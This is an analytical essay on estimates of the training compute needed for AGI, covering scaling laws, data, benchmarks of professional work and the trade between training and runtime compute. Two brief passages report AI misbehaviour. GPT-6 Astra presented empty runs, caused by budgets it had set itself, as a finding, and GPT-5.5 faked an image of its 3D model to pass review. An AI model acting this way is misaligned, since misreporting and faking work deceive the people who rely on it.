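The Chinchilla rule raises a problem for using 2020 as the reference year. Developers then followed an earlier rule from OpenAI that favoured bigger networks and less data. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much compute the earlier rule wastes. The waste is less than a factor of 10 at the scale of most recent models, but it grows with scale and reaches a factor of about 10 million at 1e36 FLOP. A developer who followed the rule that far would have trained a gigantic network on far too little data, and could have got the same performance from a run of about 1e29 FLOP that balanced network size and data.

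Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that scale, so the 10 million isn't a serious estimate. But it shows how much depends on the two to five years of preparation that Davidson allows. Experts with that long to experiment would probably have found the better rule, as DeepMind did in 2022. The 1e36 estimate then already assumes it, and anyone who also counts it as progress since 2020 is counting it twice. (The correction to Cotra's formula in an earlier section went the other way, raising the requirement, because it kept the size of the network fixed. Here it is the performance that stays fixed.)

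### Replies to the scaling argument

Epoch AI's author finds the argument of Gundlach and colleagues plausible but thinks it can't be the whole explanation. The argument rests on one set of small experiments, and models improved a lot in the year before the review without much growth in training compute. If the gains came only from using old ideas at larger scale, progress should have slowed.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the effect may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Other papers estimate a 7-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP or a 20-fold gain at 1e20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. Using larger totals from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold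 between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Future progress won't necessarily be slow. An algorithm that cuts compute by a factor of 3 today might cut it by a factor of 100 in a much larger run, where researchers would notice the improvement more easily. Forethought therefore thinks future progress could be faster or slower than the past suggests.

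The main consequence for forecasting when developers reach 1e36 is that compute and efficiency don't grow independently. If companies keep enlarging their training runs as fast as before, the historical efficiency trend may continue, whatever its cause. If spending levels off, efficiency growth would probably slow too, delaying the forecast date by more than the formula implies.

### Better data

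Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Epoch AI's author largely agrees. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining publicly available training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the oldest collection to the newest raised efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the oldest method to the newest raised it 3.7-fold. Changing both raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That total is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate gains, and the annual rate is about half the threefold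 rate of Ho and colleagues.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure may be too low for frontier models, including the small scale of their runs and their reliance on public methods. However, the gains from better data might shrink with scale. Poor text wastes a small network's limited capacity, while a large network can learn from almost any text and needs more of it. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs and hurt large ones.

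In Davidson's model, improvements like these can enter only as better software. This makes little difference for past years, since a factor of 12 saves the same compute whatever its source. It matters more for projections, because filtering the same web pages can help only so much. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a frontier model in 2028 will use 15 times the compute of the 2026 one and gain another factor of 2 from its architecture, which would multiply effective compute by 30. But the developer would face a data shortage, with less than a quarter of what it needed, so the true gain might be about 20.

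### Abilities older training might never give

The conversion also fails if an older method stops improving at some level of performance, however much compute it gets. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain is undefined beyond that level.

Davidson's reviewer suspects that some advances are like this, such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer compares it to the difference between a snap judgment and deliberate thought in people, and doubts that measurements like those of Hernandez and Brown can capture it. The reviewer thinks one more advance of this kind could be enough to reach AGI within a few years.

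Researchers have nevertheless estimated how much extra compute such advances are equivalent to. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. Another estimate equates individual post-training techniques with 5 to 30 times as much training compute. But these estimates come from tests on which models were already improving with scale. No equivalent can be calculated for a task on which an older model would have scored zero at any size.

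Other improvements matter mainly because they make large training runs possible. As Patel and Han point out, changes that keep a run stable may save almost no compute in a small experiment, but a run on hundreds of thousands of chips might fail without them.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has the opposite problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. This saving of more than 30-fold applies only to reproducing existing abilities, since someone has to train the larger model first. To the extent that published rates of algorithmic progress include distillation, multiplying a frontier run's compute by them overstates how close the run is to 1e36 FLOP.

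Effective FLOP is still a reasonable approximation. A technique worth 5 to 30 times more compute changes the total by about one OOM, and that precision is enough when the requirement is uncertain by more than ten OOMs. The preparation period in Davidson's definition also covers some of the supposed exceptions. For example, chain of thought began as a way of prompting already-trained models, and experts with a few years to experiment would very likely have discovered it.

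The record since 2020 also favours the approximation. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that progress has stayed smooth and that no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra was extrapolating. He sees one break in the trend after her forecast, when reasoning models arrived in about 2024 and the length of tasks AI could complete began to grow faster, but he doesn't think it was big enough to undermine the framework.

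Davidson allows for larger jumps outside the model. He gives about a 6% chance that a single advance near human level will be worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly for this reason, he adds about 10 percentage points to the simulations' probability that takeoff lasts less than a year. This is a sensible adjustment to a forecast, but it doesn't show that 1e36 FLOP would have been enough in 2020.

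### A high requirement or slow growth

Alexander blames efficiency growth rather than the compute requirement, based on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared Davidson's inputs with newer data and projections from Epoch AI. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but the newer figure was 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved 3-fold a year rather than the forecast 1.3-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

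Going from PaLM's 3e24 FLOP in 2022 to 1e36 takes 11.5 OOMs of growth. At 3.6-fold a year, this takes 21 years, until 2043. At 10.7-fold, it takes 11 years, until 2033. (Crox's date is earlier than 2033 because it includes a speed-up from AI doing research, which this calculation leaves out.) Keeping growth at 3.6-fold but lowering the requirement to 5e30 also gives 2033, so a threefold error in annual growth changes the date as much as a five-OOM error in the requirement.

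Alexander defends the requirement because Cotra's anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. He acknowledges that the second part is an impression, and the first depends on the disputed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency has grown 10-fold a year, the 2026 model in the table had about 1e31 effective FLOP, and its abilities may be compatible with a requirement of 1e36. If efficiency has grown only 1.3-fold a year, the same model had 4e27, and by Davidson's curve it should be able to do almost no paid work. Attributing less of AI's recent progress to better algorithms therefore strengthens the case for a lower requirement.

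A commenter on the retrospective suggests in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* that correcting the growth rate in 2020 might not have helped, because forecasters under social pressure to produce a reasonable-sounding date might have adjusted another input to compensate. There is no direct evidence of this. Cotra's own explanation is that, of the four main parts of her model, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

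Before the retrospective, Marius Hobbhahn had made a related criticism that Cotra gave the training requirement a very wide distribution but treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single fixed value. This made her forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people now expect. The Epoch AI author's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year spans 1.4 orders of magnitude for every year of progress. If the rate stayed constant, the uncertainty about efficiency would be as large as the uncertainty about the requirement after eight or nine years.

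## What existing systems reveal about the requirement

No training run so far has produced AGI. If a competently executed run fell short, it used too little compute, so requirements at or below that amount become less likely. This evidence can only raise the 1e36 estimate. Existing systems can also do more of people's work each year, which could lower the estimate, but only with a further assumption about how the tasks AI can do relate to the ones it can't.

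### Cutting off the low values

By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaStar had been trained with about 1e23 FLOP without transforming anything, so Cotra set the probability of any smaller requirement to about zero. She also lowered the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, because AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train and companies would have spent far more if they had expected large profits. This argument is weaker for more expensive runs (at AlphaStar's prices, 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion), so she gradually shrank the reduction to zero at 1e27 FLOP.

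The cut removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor, 10% from the short-horizon network and less than 5% from each of the others. Cotra counted these losses against the anchors when she set their weights. Based on the final weights, the cut removed roughly 4% to 7% of the whole distribution.

Davidson's simulations draw the requirement from this trimmed distribution, then check the other inputs against what AI could do in 2022. For example, a requirement of 1e30 FLOP with a gap of 7 orders of magnitude would mean that AI could do 20% of tasks after a training run of 1e23 FLOP, which PaLM had exceeded. If a draw fails this check, the program redraws the other inputs but keeps the requirement. Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements because existing systems fell short, so redrawing the requirement would count that evidence twice.

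The two pieces of evidence overlap only partly, though. Cotra's cut reflects the absence of transformative AI, while Davidson's check reflects how little paid work AI was doing. If the program discarded whole draws, it would remove low requirements more often than high ones, because low requirements conflict with more of the possible gaps. Keeping the requirement instead probably leaves slightly too much weight at the low end.

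Davidson also thought that even a run of 1e27 effective FLOP, about 300 times as much as PaLM's and more than anyone had yet attempted, would not be enough for 20% of tasks. Open Philanthropy's summary uses this judgement to limit the gap to 9 OOMs. The 2026 frontier model exceeded 1e27, using about 4e27 effective FLOP even assuming the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in the previous section.

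### How far a failure moves the estimate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone's beliefs about the requirement form a bell curve over OOMs with a median of 36 and a standard deviation of 4. Experience then rules out everything below 1e30 FLOP, which had 6.7% of the probability. The new median is the point that used to have 53.3% of the probability below it:

$$0.067 + \frac{1 - 0.067}{2} \approx 0.533$$

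That point is at 36.3 on the original curve, so the median rises by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, from 1e36 to 2e36. The table shows the same calculation for other cuts.

| Lowest requirement still possible (FLOP) | Probability removed | New median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4e27 | 2% | 1.2e36 |
| 1e30 | 7% | 2e36 |
| 1e31 | 11% | 3e36 |
| 2e32 | 18% | 8e36 |
| 1e34 | 31% | 4e37 |

Three of these cuts, at 4e27, 1e31 and 2e32 FLOP, match the 2026 model's effective training compute if algorithms improve 1.3-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year, respectively. Assuming faster algorithmic progress therefore means that a larger effective training run has failed to automate all cognitive tasks. Moving from the 1.3-fold rate to the 20-fold rate brings the 2026 model 4.7 orders of magnitude closer to 1e36, but it should also raise the target by about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

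Ruling out low values cannot lower the median, because their probability moves to higher values. An argument from existing systems for a lower estimate therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

### What a partial success implies

The simplest assumption is that AGI requires a fixed number of orders of magnitude more training compute than AI that can do 20% of tasks. If the 20% mark were at 1e30 FLOP instead of Davidson's 1e32, the full requirement would also fall by two orders of magnitude, from 1e36 to 1e34.

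An uncertain gap makes the fall smaller. Take the bell curve above and add a gap with a median of 4 OOMs and a standard deviation of 2, unrelated to the requirement. Learning that the 20% mark is 2 OOMs lower than expected then reduces the estimate by

$$2 \times \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 2^2} = 1.6 \text{ OOMs}$$

The new median is 2.5e34 FLOP, and the standard deviation falls from 4 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Seeing a system clearly reach the 20% mark would therefore be much more informative than seeing another fail to reach it, provided the gap is known this well.

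Davidson guessed that two more improvements as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might be enough to go from AI that can perform 20% of tasks to AI that can perform all of them, which suggests a gap of 5 orders of magnitude in training compute. He also extrapolated from brain size. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 points, which seems enough to cross the same gap. A network ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which suggests a gap of only 2 orders of magnitude. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic, and it ignores the possibility that AI is much better at some tasks than others.

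Another approach is to track AI's scores as compute grows and extend the trend to 100%. This doesn't require an estimate of the gap, but it assumes the remaining tasks resemble the ones AI has already learned.

Partial success could also mean that the comparison with brains was wrong. If networks do far better than Cotra's comparison with bees and mice predicted, the compute estimates for both easy and hard tasks should probably be lower.

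Some partial success is to be expected even if the requirement is high. Cotra thought that networks trained on short horizons, with methods much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. Her examples included customer service, booking appointments, copy-editing and routine coding. She expected this even if transformative AI needed training horizons of a year, so success at such work gives little reason to prefer a low requirement. Success at work that seemed to need long horizons or fast learning is better evidence for a low requirement.

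### Professional work in 2025 and 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as completed if a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

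On Davidson's curve, going from 2.5% to 41% of tasks takes almost 3 OOMs of effective compute. The index rose that far in about a year, while effective compute grew by roughly 1 OOM if the 10.7-fold annual rate from the previous section is right. If the projects' thresholds follow a bell curve over OOMs and progress continues at the same pace, AI would complete 95% of them after about another year and 99% after a year and a half. That would take only 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. Hinchcliffe points out in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) that the score can't keep doubling every three months, since it can't exceed 100%.

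The rise may look so steep because the index counts whole projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an error in any of them spoils it. An AI that gets each step right 83% of the time completes 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each step right 96% of the time completes more than 40%. Davidson's tasks are the smallest steps, so AI's ability at them may have improved much more gradually than the index suggests. (An AI that fails at a step one time in six can't "readily" perform it, so 83% isn't the share of tasks in his sense either.)

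Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most work, because the client supplies a brief and the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests improve, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate a profession.

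Models do much worse when they have to find out for themselves what matters. The AA-Briefcase test simulates office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

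Epoch AI found a similar difference between doing much of a task and finishing it when it tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they apply to staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, yet a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them in November.

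These results understate what AI can do at Epoch AI, because the researchers had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. If a test drops each task once AI can do it reliably, only tasks that AI can't do reliably will remain.

Nobody has measured the share of all cognitive work, weighted by wages, that AI can readily perform, so it is unclear whether AI has reached Davidson's 20% mark. If it did so in 2026, with the largest model described in the previous section, the implied requirement for full automation depends on how fast algorithms improved. If they improved 3-fold a year, the mark was at about 1e29 effective FLOP, 3 OOMs below Davidson's best guess, and the calculation with the uncertain gap lowers the full requirement to about 4e33. If they improved 20-fold a year, the mark was at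 2e32, slightly above his best guess, and the same calculation raises the full requirement to almost 2e36.

### Uneven ability and the hardest task

AI's results in mathematics are much stronger than its results in office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

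When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, it set the models' token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had been given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. A person who could do research-level mathematics would probably not need help running the experiment or making the chart.

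Models fall further behind people on open-ended work that depends on judgment than on problems with answers that a computer can check. The divide between academic subjects seems to be smaller. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics and 164 on the one for software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are modest, and both subjects have many problems whose answers a computer can check.

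The time a job takes a person is also a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, which works well for software. But the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. The last cognitive task to be automated might therefore be one that people do quickly and for little pay.

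This matters because the requirement of 1e36 FLOP is for the hardest task, and success on other tasks may be weak evidence of how much compute that task needs. If the thresholds for ten kinds of work vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs around a known average, the hardest will typically be 3 OOMs above that average. If AI then reaches the average and masters five of them, fewer candidates remain for the hardest, which lowers the expected maximum, but the remaining five are all harder than average, which raises it. The two effects almost exactly cancel, so the hardest is still expected to be 3 OOMs above the average.

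AI's success in mathematics would lower the estimated requirement if it showed that the average was lower than people thought. It would also lower the estimate of anyone who had expected mathematics to be the last task AI learned. Solving open problems would change the estimate much less for someone who had always expected practical judgment to be the hardest part.

Definitions of AGI that allow for weaknesses avoid this problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and answers "almost". He leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Davidson's definition includes nearly all of this work apart from the physical movements, and covers "about 100%" of tasks rather than "most". If a few kinds of work are much harder than the rest, AI could meet Mollick's definition with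 far less compute than it would need to meet Davidson's.

### Whether the missing ingredient was compute

A run can also fail because developers lacked the right data, gave the model poor tools or hadn't had time to learn how to train at that size. Davidson's requirement assumes that they have useful data and two to five years to experiment. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that its compute was insufficient. The probability that it was sufficient becomes

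$$P(\text{enough compute} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\epsilon p}{\epsilon p + (1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the probability before the run and $\epsilon$ is the chance that a large enough run would have failed anyway. In the earlier example, $p$ is 6.7% for a requirement below 1e30, and removing everything below that value amounts to setting $\epsilon$ to zero. If $\epsilon$ is one half, the probability falls to 3.5% and the median rises by 0.2 OOMs instead of 0.3. If $\epsilon$ is 1, nothing changes. The objection can cancel the increase in the estimate but can't turn it into a decrease.

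Poor tools explain some of the early failures. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article says that 35.7% of failures on the Remote Labor Index were incomplete or malformed files and 45.6% were work below a professional standard. The reader says a better setup might prevent the file failures. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI criticised the work and sent it back for revision, which improved the results.

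But the best model still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects, and the models differed a lot under similar conditions. Fable 5 completed 15.8% with a budget of $150 per project, while Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% with budgets of $50 per project. Trouble with ordinary software is also becoming a weaker explanation for these failures, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer.

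A lack of good feedback is harder to rule out. Computers can check a proof or run a program, so models can practise mathematics and coding with automatic feedback. Computers can't yet reliably check a design or an animation. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with people about older models' overall success rate, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. Training a model on that judge's grades would risk rewarding convincing fakes.

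If weak feedback is the problem, a run of the same size with better feedback might succeed, and the failures are weaker evidence about how much compute is needed. This is more plausible because Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than double Fable 5.1's 17.9%, and a jump that large between successive versions is unlikely to come from scale alone. But more compute might also make up for poor feedback. Cotra suggested that the models of 2020 may have been slow to learn new skills because they were too small, and a model that learned faster would need fewer graded examples.

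The objection about experimentation time is strongest for the newest runs, because nobody has had two to five years to work with runs of 1e27 FLOP. But developers have had about three years with runs of 1e25 FLOP, and better algorithms than those of 2020, and still have not produced AGI at that size. That makes 1e25 FLOP a safer lower limit. In the illustrative bell curve, excluding values below it removes 0.3% of the probability and leaves the median at 1e36 FLOP.

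## Replacing training compute with longer thinking

A model that fails at a problem on its first attempt may solve it by making a hundred attempts and submitting the best one, or by reasoning at length before answering. The extra runtime compute lets it match a model that had more training. Davidson estimated that this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more. He left it out of his best-guess scenario, so the 1e36 FLOP figure assumes no such trade.

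### Board games and maths problems

Some of Davidson's evidence came from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a program plays better if it trains for longer or searches more at each move, and Jones found a simple trade-off between the two. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson interprets this to mean that a program with ten times the training compute needs 15 times less runtime compute to play equally well. At that rate, a program with a tenth of the training compute can catch up by doing 15 times as much computation per move, and one with 3 OOMs less training compute would need to do about 3,400 times as much.

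Jones was surprised that runtime compute, which seemed so much cheaper, could replace training so easily. His eventual explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. He also suggests that each player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever has the better strategy wins. In that case, a player with ten times its opponent's compute would win ten games out of eleven. Jones warns that some of the regularity could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules, and Davidson calls Hex a toy environment.

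The other main result is from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which one language model wrote solutions and another, called a verifier, judged whether they were correct. A model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It did slightly better than a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

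Writing 100 solutions with a model 29 times smaller saved between 1.5 and 2.9 OOMs of training compute and added less than 1 OOM of runtime compute. Those 100 solutions take about 3.4 times as much compute as one from the larger model, or about seven times as much if a verifier the size of the small model reads them all. The larger model took 29 times as much compute to train if both models trained on the same amount of text, or about 850 times as much if the text grew in proportion to the model. But the small model only matched a large model that wasn't using the same method, and the problems were short ones with definite answers.

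### A billion workers from a smaller run

In an example from Davidson, developers complete a training run of 1e34 FLOP, 100 times less than AGI requires, and have enough runtime compute for 100 billion copies of the AGI that a 1e36 run would have produced. If they use that compute to run the weaker AI instead, they might get the output of 1 billion AGIs. Each worker would need 100 times more runtime compute to make up for the smaller training run.

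At Davidson's figure of 1e16 FLOP/s per copy, the hardware needed for a four-month training run of 1e34 FLOP could run the 100 billion copies. One billion AGIs running around the clock would work as many hours as 3 billion people on eight-hour days, close to the size of the world's workforce.

The table repeats the calculation for other training runs and exchange rates, using only the hardware that did the training. The last three columns show how many AGIs' worth of output that hardware could produce.

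| Training run (FLOP) | Copies of the full AGI the hardware could run | 1 OOM of runtime per OOM saved | 1.18 OOMs (Hex) | 1.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1e35 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 70 billion | 30 billion |
| 1e34 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 400 million | 100 million |
| 1e33 | 10 billion | 10 million | 3 million | 300,000 |

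Saving 3 OOMs of training compute would leave at most 10 million AGIs. That is far too few to replace everyone, though plenty for AI research, since Davidson counts only tens of thousands of people working on the software for leading systems. He expects the largest run to use about 10% of the world's computing power, so using all of it would give ten times as many AGIs, still too few. The upper end of his range therefore requires a better exchange rate than the one in his example, or a rapid increase in hardware after AI takes over AI research.

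The trade also does less to lower the forecast requirement for full automation if AGI is easier to train. If training took 1e31 FLOP, with the same runtime compute per AGI, the training hardware could run only 100 million AGIs, and saving 1 OOM of training would reduce that to the equivalent of 1 million. Developers could still use the trade to perform a difficult task once, but they would struggle to automate it everywhere.

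### Whether the model should include it

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, including the trade brings Davidson's best-guess date forward by about five years, from 2044 to about 2039. His worked cases shift by roughly two years per OOM, so this is equivalent to lowering the requirement by about 2.5 OOMs. It is less clear whether the 10,000 simulations already include the trade. The short version of the summary lists the use of runtime compute as one reason their median date is earlier than Cotra's, but the longer version describes the five years as a further change. The limit on the trade ranks seventh among the inputs that matter most for takeoff speed.

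The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* understood that the model's option to replace training compute with longer thinking was turned off, and considered this a serious flaw. The model's results are very sensitive to this trade, and the reviewer thought there was a strong case that developers would actually make it. Davidson had been unsure where to set the limit. The measurements supported trading at least a few orders of magnitude (OOMs), but no more "without additional tricks", while the theory seemed to allow the trade to continue almost indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between the two, because the reviewer had worked out a theoretical model in which the trade stops after about 3 OOMs.

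The reviewer was right about developers, who now sell models that reason at length before answering. If longer thinking can replace at most 3 orders of magnitude of training compute, no amount of it could make up for a training run smaller than 1e33 FLOP. That limit comes from one theoretical model of the tradeoff, but measurements of several techniques suggest a similar limit.

### Where extra attempts stop helping

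Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* compared several ways of making the trade in 2023. The gains depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Extra runtime compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 OOMs | About 1 OOM |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in steps or split into easier parts | 2–3 OOMs | About 2 OOMs |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 OOMs | 3–4 OOMs |

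The first row leaves out tasks that depend on particular facts or very specific skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. A model that never learned a fact can't recover it by thinking for longer. Epoch AI had seen savings as large as those in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt.

Checking matters because a correct attempt is useful only if someone can recognise it. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one right in 100 attempts. But if the checker passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers that pass will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, more than 90% of the answers that pass will be wrong.

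The results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, show the same difference. Epoch AI estimated that, with unlimited submissions and near-perfect accuracy, 6 OOMs of runtime compute could replace 4 OOMs of training compute. With only ten submissions, 1.45 OOMs of runtime compute replaced about 1 OOM of training compute, and no further savings were possible. The larger estimate extrapolates over twice the range of the data, and more attempts eventually stopped helping on an easier set of maths problems.

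Epoch AI repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiment and found that weak players needed 1.6 OOMs more search to replace 1 OOM of training. Strong players needed only 1.1 OOMs more search to replace 1.6 OOMs of training. But the trade disappeared as play became perfect, because a larger network could not reach that level without more search.

Combining techniques can save more training compute than using one alone, although many of them overlap. For example, searching through possible answers and generating repeated attempts both rely on running the model more times. Unless answers are easy to check, Epoch AI expected combinations to save at most about 2 to 3 OOMs, and less on many tasks. Even with new techniques of a similar kind, it did not expect savings above 3 to 4 OOMs. These estimates support the reviewer's limit, but the measurements predate reasoning models, and Epoch AI had too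 little data to estimate how much training compute chain of thought could save.

### What reasoning models add

The first reasoning models' gains were equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in compute, or 1 OOM, which is the bottom of Davidson's range. Developers also trained these models to reason well, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of longer thinking alone.

Written reasoning also seems to matter a lot for long tasks, since the time horizons compared earlier were about three minutes without it and 12 hours with it. But the two measurements used different models, questions and tools, so nobody can convert the gap into orders of magnitude of training compute.

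Extra time has helped less with work that is hard to check. In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 tests, agents failed most freelance projects even with up to 24 hours for each. Generating many versions and choosing the best would require a reliable judge, but people would have accepted at most about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects that the centre's AI judge passed.

These results show that longer thinking can replace some training compute and that this trade-off varies between tasks. They don't test whether the trade-off ends after 3 orders of magnitude, because none of them comes from giving one model steadily more time and recording when its score stopped rising.

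### A curve through 1e36

If developers can replace training with thinking, the requirement is a curve rather than a single number. Let $R$ be the runtime compute per AGI-equivalent worker in FLOP/s, and let $k$ be the number of OOMs of runtime compute needed to save 1 OOM of training. Starting from Davidson's estimates, the training requirement is

$$T(R) = 10^{36} \times \left(\frac{10^{16}}{R}\right)^{1/k}$$

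until the trade reaches its limit. With $k$ = 1, a worker that uses 1e18 FLOP/s needs a training run of 1e34 FLOP, as in Davidson's example. Open Philanthropy's summary defines AGI as AI that can perform every task without this trade, so 1e36 is the point on the curve where $R$ is 1e16.

Running 1 billion AGIs for a year at 1e16 FLOP/s each takes about 3e32 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 1e36 FLOP used to train them. With $k$ = 1, total compute is lowest when training and running use the same amount, about 1.7e34 FLOP each. The total is then about 30 times less than 1e36. For a developer who needs only 10 million AGIs for research, the best training run is smaller still, at about 1.7e33 FLOP. If the exchange rate held for every task, automating the economy would not require a 1e36 FLOP training run.

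Developers sometimes do the reverse, using more training compute so that the model needs less compute to run. Epoch AI calculated that training a smaller language model on more data could cut the compute needed to run it by 0.7 OOMs, but would require 1.2 OOMs more training compute. This makes sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Two training runs that use the same amount of compute may therefore produce models of different ability, because one developer used part of that compute to make its model more efficient to run.

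The curve probably has a different shape for each task, which matters because 1e36 FLOP is the requirement for the hardest task. Extra attempts help most with mathematics and programming, which AI already does well, and least with work that requires judgment. If the last tasks to be automated resemble the freelance projects, longer thinking might lower the training requirement for AI research by 2 or 3 OOMs and the requirement for all cognitive tasks by much less. AI research could then speed up well before AI could do everything, and the effective FLOP gap would be wider than Davidson assumed.

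Long horizons are another reason for doubt. In Cotra's formula, cutting training compute by 2 OOMs could mean using a smaller network, or keeping the network the same size and shortening its data points from 8.8 hours to about five minutes. The evidence from Hex, maths and programming doesn't address whether thinking for longer can replace what a model would have learned from the longer data points. A model with too little experience of how projects go wrong might spend its extra time refining a bad plan.

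Lowering the requirement because of this trade can also count the same gain twice. Some estimates of algorithmic progress already include the improvement from reasoning models. A forecaster who multiplies the size of recent training runs by such an estimate, and then subtracts 1 to 3 OOMs from 1e36 for longer thinking, has counted part of that improvement twice. Evidence from current systems needs the same care. If a model can do a task only with 100 times the usual runtime compute, its training compute is enough only with that much thinking, and doing the task with the usual runtime compute would require more training compute.

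## Proposals for a lower figure

Several forecasters have proposed training requirements thousands or millions of times smaller than 1e36 FLOP. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded AI Futures Project; Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI; Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher; and John Crox, whose 2025 review of Davidson's inputs was mentioned earlier. Their figures assume algorithms from different years, and some are for AGI while others are for transformative AI.

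| Source | Date | Median (FLOP) | Target | Algorithms | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 3e29 | TAI | 2020 | None given |
| Davidson, main simulations | 2023 | 1e36 | AGI | 2020 | More than 11 OOMs between the 10th and 90th percentiles (reconstructed) |
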